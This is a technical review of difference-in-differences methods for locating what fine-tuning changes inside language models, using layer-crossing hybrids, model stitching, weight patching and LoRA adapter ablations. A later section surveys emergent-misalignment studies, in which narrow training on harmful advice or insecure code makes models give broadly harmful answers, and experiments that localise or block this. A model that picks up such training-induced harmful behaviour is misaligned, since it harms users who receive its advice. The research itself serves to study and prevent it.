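Patching from a tuned model into its base model does not show whether the tuned late layers would help without the tuned early ones. To test this, Zhou builds hybrids that take their early layers from one model and their late layers from the other, then computes a DiD from their scores.

### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou gives a base model and its descendant the same plain prompt, and each model generates text by repeatedly choosing its most likely next token. At the first position where the two texts differ, Zhou records the descendant's token, $t^+$, and the base model's token, $t^-$.

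The next step is to cut both models at the same depth, about 60% of the way through (layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). The early layers of one model process the prompt and the agreed text, and the resulting vectors at every token position go into the late layers of either model. The late layers compute their own keys and values from these vectors, so nothing else passes between the models. In all four combinations, the descendant's final normalisation and output matrix produce the logits. The score is the margin between the two tokens:

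$$Y(U,L) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-)$$

Here $U$ is the state that the early layers produce and $L$ is the set of late layers. With $B$ for the base model and $D$ for the descendant, the effects of swapping in the tuned late layers, and the difference between these effects, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_B &= Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B) \\
\Delta_D &= Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B) \\
C &= \Delta_D - \Delta_B
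\end{aligned}$$

Like an ordinary ablation effect, $\Delta_D$ is the intact descendant's margin minus its margin with the tuning of the late layers undone. $\Delta_B$ measures the effect of adding the tuned late layers to an otherwise untuned model. A positive $C$ means that the tuned late layers raise the margin more when their input comes from the early layers they were tuned with.

### The average over five model pairs

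Zhou applied the method to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts on conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned late layers raised the margin by 2.439 logits when they received the tuned model's early state and by 0.759 when they received the base model's. Replacing the tuned early layers with the base model's therefore reduced the late layers' effect by 1.680 logits, to less than a third of its size.

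As with any DiD, the order of subtraction does not matter. In this table, $y$ is the intact base model's margin and $e$ is what the tuned early layers add when the late layers are untuned:

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early state | $y$ | $y + 0.759$ | 0.759 |
| Tuned early state | $y + e$ | $y + e + 2.439$ | 2.439 |
| Effect of tuned early layers | $e$ | $e + 1.680$ | 1.680 |

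The unknown $e$ cancels, so the tuned early layers also add 1.680 more when the late layers are tuned. Zhou describes $C$ as the late layers' dependence on earlier computation, but the number is equally consistent with the early layers depending on late layers that can use their output.

All five pairs had a positive $C$, from 1.253 for Llama to 2.534 for Mistral. The 95% interval for the average runs from 1.603 to 1.757, but it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Treating the five values as a sample of model families gives a wider interval, from about 1.0 to 2.3.

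A model can have a large late effect without a large $C$. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits given the base model's early state and by 3.275 given OpenMath2's own, a difference of −0.154 with an interval that includes zero. Measuring the late effect only inside each tuned model would not distinguish OpenMath2 from the instruction-tuned models, because the effect is large in both cases.

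### Seven descendants of one Llama model

Differences in architecture could explain some of the spread between the five families. Zhou therefore also compared seven released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same boundary and 1,400 prompts:

| Descendant | Training | $C$ (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | −0.535 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | SFT | +0.458 |
| R1-Distill | Reasoning written by the DeepSeek-R1 model | +1.391 |
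| Meta Instruct | Meta's own post-training | +1.570 |
| Hermes 3 | General instruction tuning | +1.646 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | SFT, then DPO | +1.732 |
| Tülu 3 final | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | +2.202 |

These models also differ in their data and training history, so the table cannot show which property of training makes late layers depend on early ones. Zhou studies this question with adapters trained for the purpose.

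The three Tülu rows come from successive checkpoints of one model, with increases of 1.274 after DPO and 0.470 after the final reinforcement learning. Zhou warns against reading these increases as the effects of the training stages, and the design gives several reasons for caution.

Zhou finds the first disagreement with the base model separately for each checkpoint. After DPO, a model may first disagree with the base model at an earlier word than it did after SFT, and may predict a different token there. The three values are therefore averages over different pairs of tokens at different points in the text. The output matrix and final normalisation also come from the descendant being tested, so $C$ could grow merely because DPO enlarged the differences between logits, as with the layer ablations before and after DPO.

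Changing only the text can change $C$ by about as much as the last step does. With the same models and boundary, Meta Instruct has a $C$ of 1.570 on the 1,400 prompts and 1.253 on the 600 prompts of the five-family comparison.

Fixing the tokens and the output matrix would make the three values comparable, but the step from SFT to DPO would still mix several interactions. Let $I(a,b)$ be the DiD between the changes that stage $a$ made to the early layers and the changes that stage $b$ made to the late ones. Then

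$$C_{\text{DPO}} - C_{\text{SFT}} = I(\text{DPO},\text{DPO}) + I(\text{DPO},\text{SFT}) + I(\text{SFT},\text{DPO})$$

The first term involves DPO alone, while the other two measure how DPO's changes to one part of the network combine with SFT's changes to the other part. A researcher would have to exchange layers directly between the SFT and DPO checkpoints to isolate the first term.

### Coordinates, boundary and tokens

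Zhou ran several checks on the five-family result. In a basic test of the code, Zhou put a model's own state back into that model, which reproduced its original logits exactly.

Tuning might store the same information along different directions of the residual stream. Late layers from the other model would then process it incorrectly, and $C$ would be positive only because the two halves use different coordinates. To test this, Zhou used half the prompts to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' states and applied it to the other half. The average $C$ was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it. A single rotation therefore cannot explain the result, but it also would not correct a change that affects only a few features or varies with the prompt.

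The result also does not come from one lucky choice of boundary, because $C$ was positive in all five families wherever Zhou made the cut:

| Boundary | Average $C$ | Range across families |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of depth | 1.667 | 0.393 to 3.153 |
| 60% | 1.692 | 0.538 to 3.161 |
| 80% | 1.146 | 0.624 to 1.712 |
| 90% | 0.843 | 0.376 to 1.473 |
| Last layer only | 0.340 | 0.154 to 0.538 |

However, the size of $C$ varies fivefold, so it describes a particular cut and does not show which layers are responsible. Estimates for single families are also less stable than the average. This sweep used a separate fixed set of disagreements, and at 60% of depth its family estimates ranged from 0.538 to 3.161, compared with 1.253 to 2.534 in the main analysis.

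The choice of token matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements in the same texts, $C$ was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. Measuring at the first disagreement therefore favours a large effect, and at most positions two related models may not disagree. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at an earlier point, before the models diverged, 3% of the effect remained, which suggests that the token pair alone does not produce the result.

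Replacing the descendant's output matrix with the base model's gave 1.704, almost the same as the original 1.680. Because the shared texts are unlike normal chat, Zhou repeated the test on texts that each model had written alone and got averages of 1.51 and 1.49.

Zhou tested whether a single token can affect the final answer by having intact descendants continue from either their own token or the base model's on grade-school mathematics problems. For Meta Instruct, accuracy was 74.9% with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. For the final Tülu model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%. The choice of token has some practical importance, but the intact descendant wrote the rest of the answer each time, so the experiment does not show how a hybrid would perform.

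### When hybrids simply lose their preference

These checks do not rule out the simpler explanation that exchanging layers disrupts both models and the descendant was more confident to begin with. Suppose the base model scores its own token 1 logit higher than the descendant's, and the descendant scores its own 3 logits higher than the base model's, so their margins are −1 and +3. Suppose also that neither model's late layers can use the other's early state, so both hybrids have a margin of 0. Then $\Delta_B = 0 - (-1) = 1$, $\Delta_D = 3 - 0 = 3$, and $C = 2$.

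If both models preferred their own token by 3 logits, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_D$ would both be 3 and $C$ would be zero. The OpenMath2 results are close to this pattern, and Zhou takes them as evidence that the mathematical tuning in the late layers works well on the base model's state. The late layers may instead have removed the base model's preference without adding a mathematical one. Zhou reports the two effects but not the four average margins, which would help to distinguish these explanations. A test that swaps the models' labels shows that the positive average is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00005), but a real difference in confidence would also produce a low p-value.

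Zhou's data on top-ranked tokens suggest that some of this confusion occurs. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones changed the top-ranked token in 48.6% of cases but put the descendant's token first in only 22.3%. In most of the remaining 26.3%, the top token must have been one that neither intact model ranked first. The opposite hybrid, which combined the descendant's early state with the base model's late layers, put the descendant's token first in nearly half of cases.

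Independent evidence also suggests that tuned models tend to have more extreme preferences. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Among texts of the same kind, the log-odds of the two answers had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training. Testing $C$ on cases where both intact models prefer their own token by the same amount would remove this difference in confidence.

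### Stitching a base model to its supervised checkpoint

Model stitching, an older technique, joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Laubrock used it to find where SFT had changed judgments of authorship in OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open models with about seven and eight billion weights. Unlike Zhou, Laubrock took the final normalisation and output matrix from whichever model supplied the upper layers.

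The score is d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology. It is zero when the model's preference for answering "AI" is no stronger for AI texts than for human ones, and negative when the preference is stronger for the human texts. On 238 summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus fell from 0.43 before SFT to −0.04 after it. Joining the models after the first 8 of 32 layers gives four cells, from which one can calculate the DiD that Laubrock does not report:

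| | Base upper layers | SFT upper layers | Effect of SFT upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | 0.43 | 0.59 | +0.16 |
| SFT lower layers | −0.50 | −0.04 | +0.46 |
| Effect of SFT lower layers | −0.93 | −0.63 | +0.30 |

Using the SFT lower layers reduced sensitivity regardless of which upper layers followed, while using the SFT upper layers raised it. The decline therefore seems to come from the first eight layers, which the DiD of 0.30 alone would not have shown.

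SFT affected another task at a different depth. The Apertus base model mostly got negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.87. After SFT, d′ rose to 4.15, the maximum for this test. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model still reached the maximum, but d′ fell to 1.33 with the first 12 and to −0.94 with the first 16. The improvement therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

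A DiD would be misleading for the negated statements because the score reached its maximum. When Laubrock joined the models after layer 12, using the SFT model's upper layers instead of the base model's raised the score by 2.20 with the base model's lower layers. It added nothing with the SFT model's lower layers, where the score was already at the maximum. The DiD of −2.20 could mean that either half of the SFT model can produce the gain alone, or just that the score could not go any higher.

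Stitching replaces the state at every token position. Laubrock also exchanged states at selected positions, and found that by layer 16 the change in authorship judgments no longer lay in the tokens of the text. Giving the SFT version of Apertus the base model's states for the text left d′ near zero (−0.11), while giving it those for the question and answer cue after the text restored d′ to 0.41. In lower layers, the text tokens carried part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

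### The control that Laubrock did not run

Some hybrids scored outside the range of their two source models. Apertus with only its first layer taken from the SFT checkpoint scored 0.73, better than either source model. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the summaries of textbook chapters, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range. A result like the −0.50 in the table above may therefore include damage from combining layers of two models.

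To test for such damage, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints together and had the hybrids judge whether statements about various facts were true, a task that SFT had hardly affected. Only one of the 28 hybrids fell reliably outside its parents' range, and only slightly. This shows that stitching does not disturb every judgment.

But the models were good at this second task, with a d′ between 1.37 and 1.78, and were close to chance on authorship. A small disturbance can easily reorder texts that a model barely distinguishes, while leaving clear preferences intact. Laubrock says the right control would be a task that SFT left unchanged and on which the models are also near chance, and that the study did not include one. In DiD terms, the comparison task was less fragile than the task of interest, so subtracting its small deviations would remove too little of the general damage. Laubrock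 therefore claims only that the early layers' weights are enough to carry the difference into another network, and leaves open whether those layers compute it.

### Carrying digits between two tuned checkpoints

In a second study from November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) exchanged states between the SFT checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and the final one, which had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. Both checkpoints had been through SFT, so the comparison leaves that stage out. Dalton wanted to find out whether the later training changed how the model represents a carry in addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when digits add up to ten or more.

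Dalton takes two addition problems that differ in the carry into one column. One checkpoint, the writer, processes the problem with the opposite carry. Its states for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation then go into the other checkpoint, the reader, at layer 27 of 32. The score $m$ is the reader's margin between the digit that the opposite carry would give and the original digit. As a control, Dalton also inserts the writer's states from the original problem, so the checkpoint changes but the carry does not:

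$$\text{carry effect} = m(\text{opposite carry}) - m(\text{same problem})$$

This subtracts the disturbance from joining two checkpoints before any comparison between them begins, a step that Zhou's design lacks.

On 64 controlled problems, the carry effect was −0.006 nats within the SFT checkpoint and −0.016 within the final one. The exchange never produced the answer that the opposite carry implied. With no carry effect for later training to alter, a comparison between checkpoints can show very little.

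Dalton then looked at 15 pairs of problems from the models' own written reasoning. In these the carry effects were positive:

| | SFT reader | Final reader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT writer | 0.29 | 0.38 | +0.09 |
| Final writer | 0.21 | 0.27 | +0.06 |

The DiD, computed from unrounded figures, is −0.025 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. At layer 28 it is −0.058, and the interval also includes zero. In this sample, a reader seems to have used the other checkpoint's states about as well as its own. But the sample is small, and Dalton treats the result as exploratory because the controlled test had failed.

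This does not contradict Zhou's positive values. Zhou compares tuned models with base models, so SFT can contribute to $C$, and exchanges the states at every position. Dalton's cut also comes late in the network, where Zhou's values were smaller.

Dalton also exchanged written reasoning instead of vectors. For 100 sums, each checkpoint read either its own worked solution or the other's and then gave the answer. Replacing the SFT checkpoint's reasoning with the final checkpoint's raised accuracy from 89% to 96% when the SFT checkpoint answered and from 91% to 95% when the final checkpoint answered. The DiD is −3 percentage points (interval from −8 to 1), so the later training improved the reasoning the model wrote without clearly changing how well it used the reasoning it read. The problems were easy, since both checkpoints got at least 98% right without any reasoning.

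### Copying weights instead of activations

Exchanging activations and exchanging weights are equivalent for a whole block of layers. Feeding the output of the descendant's early layers into the base model's late layers gives the same result as copying those early layers into the base model. The two operations differ for a single head or neuron, because a component with copied weights still receives its input from the recipient model.

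Patching a component's activation brings in the effects of tuning on earlier layers, which copying the component's weights leaves out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Weight Patching* to look for the components in which training stored a new ability.

Sun and colleagues studied formatting instructions, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters, in pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models. They first found a direction in the tuned model's residual stream that distinguishes prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. Their measure $F$ is how closely a model's state matches this direction. The score for a component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that its copied weights close:

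$$E_w(c) = E\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right]$$

On the capital-letters task, the components ranked highest by activation patching were mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while those ranked highest by weight patching were mostly MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the top-ranked heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the top-ranked neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the change originates in the early neurons and that the middle heads collect and route it.

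The copying method could exaggerate this contrast. For a neuron, they copy all the weights, but for a head only the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the same keys and values. The heads' scores therefore omit any tuning stored in the keys or values. They also kept only the six formatting tasks for which they could find a reliable direction, which limits the conclusion.

The score is also a single difference rather than a DiD. It corresponds to Zhou's $\Delta_B$ divided by the gap between the models, and it can become unstable on prompts where that gap is small. To complete the four cells, a researcher would also put the component's old weights back into the tuned model. With $f_0$ and $f_1$ for the component's computation before and after tuning, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ for its inputs in the two models, the DiD in its output would be

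$$\left[f_1(x_1) - f_0(x_1)\right] - \left[f_1(x_0) - f_0(x_0)\right]$$

A value near zero would mean that the component's new weights change its output by about the same amount in both models. A large value would mean that the effect of the new weights depends on how tuning changed the component's input. Applying the same subtraction to $F$ would show whether this dependence matters for following the instruction.

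Testing every neuron this way is slow. Copying neurons one at a time on three graphics cards took Sun and colleagues about 25 hours for a three-billion-weight model and 20 days for a 13-billion-weight one. They also estimated each effect by multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of $F$, which took under 30 seconds for either model. This method identified 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one. It can therefore supply a shortlist for exact tests, though in large models the shortlist will miss many important neurons.

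## Adapters switched off, frozen and trained for comparison

A new behaviour is much easier to locate in a model if the researcher decides in advance where training can store it. Adapters allow this because they keep everything that training adds separate from the original weights. A researcher can remove all or part of what was added, or train two adapters that differ in only one respect and compare them.

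### How to remove a LoRA adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, alongside it. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192. With rank 1, $Ax$ is a single number that measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and the adapter adds the fixed vector $B$ to the output in proportion to that number.

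Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so a new adapter contributes nothing. Setting the factor $\alpha/r$ to zero after training removes the second term and restores the original model exactly. Replacing an attention head's output with zero is questionable, but an adapter's output was zero before training.

Switching an adapter off restores the model it was trained on only if training changed nothing else and the adapter is still separate from that model's weights. Developers often merge the adapter into the weights by adding $(\alpha/r)BA$ to $W$, which avoids extra computation when the model runs. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the same product recovers $W$, although low-precision arithmetic can leave small rounding errors. If the adapter was trained on an instruction-tuned model, switching it off leaves that model's preference tuning in place.

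Researchers can also scale an adapter down without switching it off. Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, trained a Qwen model with two billion weights to play dialogue games such as Wordle, which lowered its scores on general tests. Multiplying the adapter by 0.85 brought the average general score to 44.14 in the final evaluation, close to the untrained model's 44.24. But some individual scores were still far from their values before training. The score on an instruction-following test was 51.9, down from 68.5, and the score on a set of reasoning tasks was 30.5, up from 0.

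### Switched off, frozen or never trained

A frozen adapter still contributes to the output, but its weights no longer change. People often confuse switching an adapter off with freezing it or training without it.

| Operation | What the adapter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it off | Contributes nothing to the finished model | Does the finished model need what this adapter contributes? |
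| Freezing it | Contributes as before while other parts train | Does later training need to change this adapter to have its effect? |
| Training without it | Never exists | Does training need this adapter to produce the behaviour? |

The answers can differ a lot when several adapters learn together. Suppose that training adapters $P$ and $Q$ jointly produces $P^*$ and $Q^*$, and that training $Q$ alone produces $Q'$. With $Y$ for the score and 0 for an absent adapter, the two losses are

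$$\begin{aligned}
\text{switching } P \text{ off} &= Y(P^*, Q^*) - Y(0, Q^*) \\
\text{training without } P &= Y(P^*, Q^*) - Y(0, Q')
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the pair scores 85, $Q^*$ by itself scores 50, and $Q'$ scores 80. Switching $P$ off then lowers the score by 35 points, and training without it lowers the score by 5. The 30-point difference is the part of the drop that $Q$ can learn to make up when it is trained without $P$.

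Freezing a new adapter while $B$ is still zero amounts to training without it, but freezing it later preserves what it has learned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) in effect freezes an adapter trained on harmful answers by merging it into the model, then trains a new adapter on good answers. The harmful changes stay in the weights, and the new adapter has to counteract them. Switching off the new adapter would therefore bring back the harmful model, not the original one.

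Li accidentally froze the adapters in two of the six training stages described in the first version of the paper, so those stages did not change any weights. In one, the loading function had marked the adapter as not trainable. The run finished normally and saved a copy identical to the adapter it started from. In the other, the training software froze the adapter while setting up a reference copy. The log still showed 16.8 million trainable parameters and gradients above zero at all 54 steps, but the freeze was visible in the measured difference between the model in training and the reference copy, which stayed at exactly zero.

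### Adapters that learned together

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, show how much jointly trained adapters can depend on one another. They trained rank-1 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model but produced 73% to 90% of the improvement from training all the weights.

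They then switched off all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters. Together with the untuned model, this gives the four cells of a DiD, which they do not compute. Here their accuracies are converted into numbers of correct answers:

| Adapters switched on | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 417 | 97 |
| Attention only | 4 | 422 | 100 |
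| MLP only | 11 | 450 | 102 |
| Both | 15 | 455 | 115 |
| DiD | 7 | 0 | 10 |

On AIME, the MLP adapters add 11 correct answers when the attention adapters are on and 4 when they are off, so the DiD is 7. Switching off only the MLP adapters removes 11 correct answers, and switching off only the attention adapters removes 4. These losses total 15, but the two sets together gained only 8, so treating each loss as that set's share of the improvement would count some of it twice. On MATH500, the two contributions add up exactly to the combined gain.

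With only the attention adapters switched on, the model solves 4 AIME problems, compared with 7 for the untuned model. Training only the attention adapters would probably not have lowered the score to 4, since training would have started from that 7. The score is probably low because these adapters learned to work with changes that the MLP adapters were making at the same time. But the gap is only three problems, and Ward and colleagues did not train either set separately, so their results don't show how much lower the score would have been if they had trained without the MLP adapters.

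### Adapters that cause emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced it by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and showed that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that separately trained models represent the misbehaviour along similar directions, and that intervening on a direction taken from one model could suppress misbehaviour in another.

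If a model has only a few rank-1 adapters, a researcher can switch off each one in turn and measure general misbehaviour, on unrelated questions, and narrow misbehaviour, on the subject of the training data. The fall in general misbehaviour minus the fall in narrow misbehaviour is a difference-in-differences between tasks. It would be large for an adapter that spreads the misbehaviour to other subjects, and near zero for one that both kinds of misbehaviour require.

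Later work supports the basic finding but complicates the explanation. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the single-adapter experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, and the model again became broadly misaligned. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction changed abruptly during training, at a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour. Rao and colleagues also saw an abrupt change, around step 200, but it did not coincide with the start of the misbehaviour. (The misbehaviour scores they cite for this come from their rank-32 adapter, so the comparison is not exact.)

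They also tried to reverse the damage by continuing training on safe financial advice. About 40 examples seemed to be enough, and the model then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the model misbehave again. Much of the apparent resistance had come from the length of the answers, so datasets in such comparisons need to match on superficial properties as well as subject.

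Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, removed part of an adapter's effect instead of the whole adapter. They trained three adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each of the three kinds of advice. For each tuned model, they found the five heads that moved the starting model most towards the misalignment direction when patched into it. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. They then ran each tuned model side by side with the starting model on the same text, and replaced the outputs of the tuned model's five heads with those of the same heads in the starting model.

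Another model judged how often the answers were both harmful and coherent. As a control, Haseeb and Tahir replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers. They report the difference from this control, which is a DiD between components:

| Training data | Intact | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced | DiD (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 10.6 | 1.7 to 20.2 |
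| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 42.8 | 31.9 to 53.9 |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 31.5 | 19.7 to 44.7 |

General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the answers stayed as coherent as before and scores on 30 easy mathematics questions changed by at most one. The chosen heads also reduced misbehaviour more than any random set did. But with only ten random sets, the lowest possible p-value for each model is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the test used only nine prompts.

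The result is weaker evidence about which weights matter. The replaced outputs include the adapter's effects on all earlier layers, so its changes to these five heads may be only part of the cause. Haseeb and Tahir measured only general misbehaviour, not harmful advice on the training subject. If that advice fell just as much, the heads would be involved in producing misbehaviour on any subject rather than in spreading it beyond the training subject. They also trained each model only once, so a model from another run on the same data might depend on different heads.

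### Blocking a direction during training

Some researchers intervene on the misalignment direction during training as well as afterwards, and the two can have opposite effects.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied several Qwen2.5 models in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Removing a finished model's own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from that direction while it trained on harmful medical advice raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions left the rate at or below its usual level, and the result held in three training runs.

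Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, got the opposite result with a different intervention. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and extracted a small set of directions that distinguished the two. Deleting these directions from the residual stream throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect.

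The difference between steering and deleting may explain the conflict. Steering adds a fixed push, which training can cancel by making the weights push harder the other way. Deletion removes whatever the weights write along those directions, however strong it is. The training methods also differ, since Drake and Eberstadt retrained all the weights in the steering experiment and Nadaf used adapters.

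Nadaf also looked at narrow misbehaviour, and the deletion eliminated that too. It therefore kept the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all, and subtracting the narrow effect from the general one would leave little sign that the deletion specifically affected its spread. Nadaf then tried three edits to the weights after training, and the tendency to misbehave survived all of them.

Adapters are easy to remove, but a model trained through one may learn something different from a model trained in full, so results from adapters may not carry over. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code both ways. The model gave 3.4% misaligned answers with low-rank adapters and 0.3% with full training, and the two methods moved its internal state in opposite directions along the misalignment axis.

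### The same answers, requested in two ways

Zhou could not tell from the released Llama descendants why some late layers depend so much on the early ones, and so also trained pairs of adapters that differ only in how their training prompts request an answer format. Every training problem appears with its answer in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, and plain text written backwards. One adapter in each pair learns from prompts that request the format in ordinary English, and the other from prompts that use an invented code such as "DAX".

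The problems, answers and training settings are otherwise identical. Zhou trained three pairs on Qwen3-4B-Base and three on Llama-3.1-8B, each pair with its own random seed. All twelve tuned models used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems, so one could hardly tell them apart by success rate alone.

For each adapter, Zhou exchanged layers with the base model and computed the contrast $C$, which measures how much more the tuned late layers help when they follow the tuned early layers. This is already a DiD. The experiment's result is the difference between two of them:

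$$C_{\text{code}} - C_{\text{English}} = \left(\Delta_D - \Delta_B\right)_{\text{code}} - \left(\Delta_D - \Delta_B\right)_{\text{English}}$$

where $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_B$ are the effects of the tuned late layers after the tuned and the base early layers. The calculation needs eight cells. Its advantage over a single $C$ is that it cancels any disturbance from joining two models that is equally large for both adapters.

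| Seed | Qwen $C$, English | Qwen $C$, codes | Qwen difference | Llama $C$, English | Llama $C$, codes | Llama difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Learning codes increased $C$ in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already recognise an English request for JSON, so newly trained late layers can use their output. A code means nothing to the base model, so the early layers have to learn it first. Training alone does not seem to produce the dependence. Adapters trained on plain computer code or biomedical text had a $C$ of almost zero on general prompts (−0.002 and +0.018), although both had become better at predicting text in their subject.

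On Llama, five of the six values of $C$ are negative, meaning that the tuned late layers helped more after the base model's early layers than after their own. The tuned early layers may already have raised the margin, leaving the late layers less to add. In two of the Llama pairs, learning codes brought a negative interaction closer to zero but did not make it positive. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learning codes raises $C$, but not that it always makes late layers depend on early ones.

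The size of the change is also uncertain. Zhou gives 95% bootstrap intervals of 3.07 to 9.47 for Qwen and 2.11 to 6.70 for Llama, which run almost exactly from the lowest seed to the highest. This is nearly inevitable with three seeds, because one resample in 27 (3.7%) draws the lowest seed all three times, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. A t-interval from the same three seeds, which uses a multiplier of 4.30 because the sample is so small, runs from −3.0 to 14.1 for Qwen and from −1.7 to 10.0 for Llama.

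Treating the six pairs as one sample gives stronger evidence. Their average is 4.87, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.8. If the change were equally likely to go either way, all six would have the same sign in only about 1 in 32 experiments. More seeds would mainly help measure the size of the change.

Zhou also changed the score during the analysis. The margin compares the first token of the right answer with an alternative token. Originally, the alternative was the base model's highest-ranked wrong token on each prompt. Because the English and code prompts differ, the two adapters had the same alternative in only 2 of 468 test cases, so subtracting one $C$ from the other would usually have compared margins measured against different tokens. Zhou switched to the base model's highest-ranked wrong token on a shared prompt that contained neither request, and rescored the one pair that had already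 been run, Llama with seed 60.

The correction was necessary, and Zhou made it before pooling the results, but it shows how much the choice of alternative matters. Using the correct token's logit alone, without an alternative, gives +4.13 on Llama but +2.15 on Qwen (interval 0.06 to 5.05). Over half of the Qwen result therefore comes from changes in the alternative token's logit.

### Repeating the same training stage

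The Qwen pairs differ by a factor of three although only the seed changed. The same problem appears in ordinary preference tuning, where the effects are much smaller. Li trained a game-playing model with SFT and then several stages of DPO, running the first DPO stage twice from the same starting point. The two runs differed by 0.36 points on the games and 1.34 points on the general tests.

The second figure is large enough to change the conclusion. Compared with the model before DPO, the first run lowered the general score by 0.26 points and the repeat raised it by 1.08. With only one run, a researcher could have reported either that DPO slightly harms general ability or that it improves it.

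Scores vary between evaluations even when the weights don't change. Two stages accidentally left the adapter frozen, so Li scored the same weights three times under different names and got 43.85, 44.09 and 43.35, a spread of 0.74 points. The gap of 0.36 on the games is smaller than this, so training may not have caused it.

Li also measured the effect of each DPO stage on the game score in two separate series of evaluations, one during development and one with all models tested on the same machine:

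| Stage | Development series | Single-machine series |
|---|---|---|
| First DPO stage | +2.98 | +1.49 |
| Second DPO stage | −1.31 | +1.34 |
| Third DPO stage | +3.00 | −2.07 |

The score changes at the second and third stages had opposite signs in the two series. Training and evaluation both varied between the series, so the table cannot show which was responsible, but an estimate from either series alone would have been unreliable. The test set had only 67 games, which probably contributed. The initial SFT stage raised the score from 13.05 to 43.85, a gain too large for variation of this size to reverse. Li describes the scores across the DPO stages as a trajectory and declines to treat the steps as causal effects.
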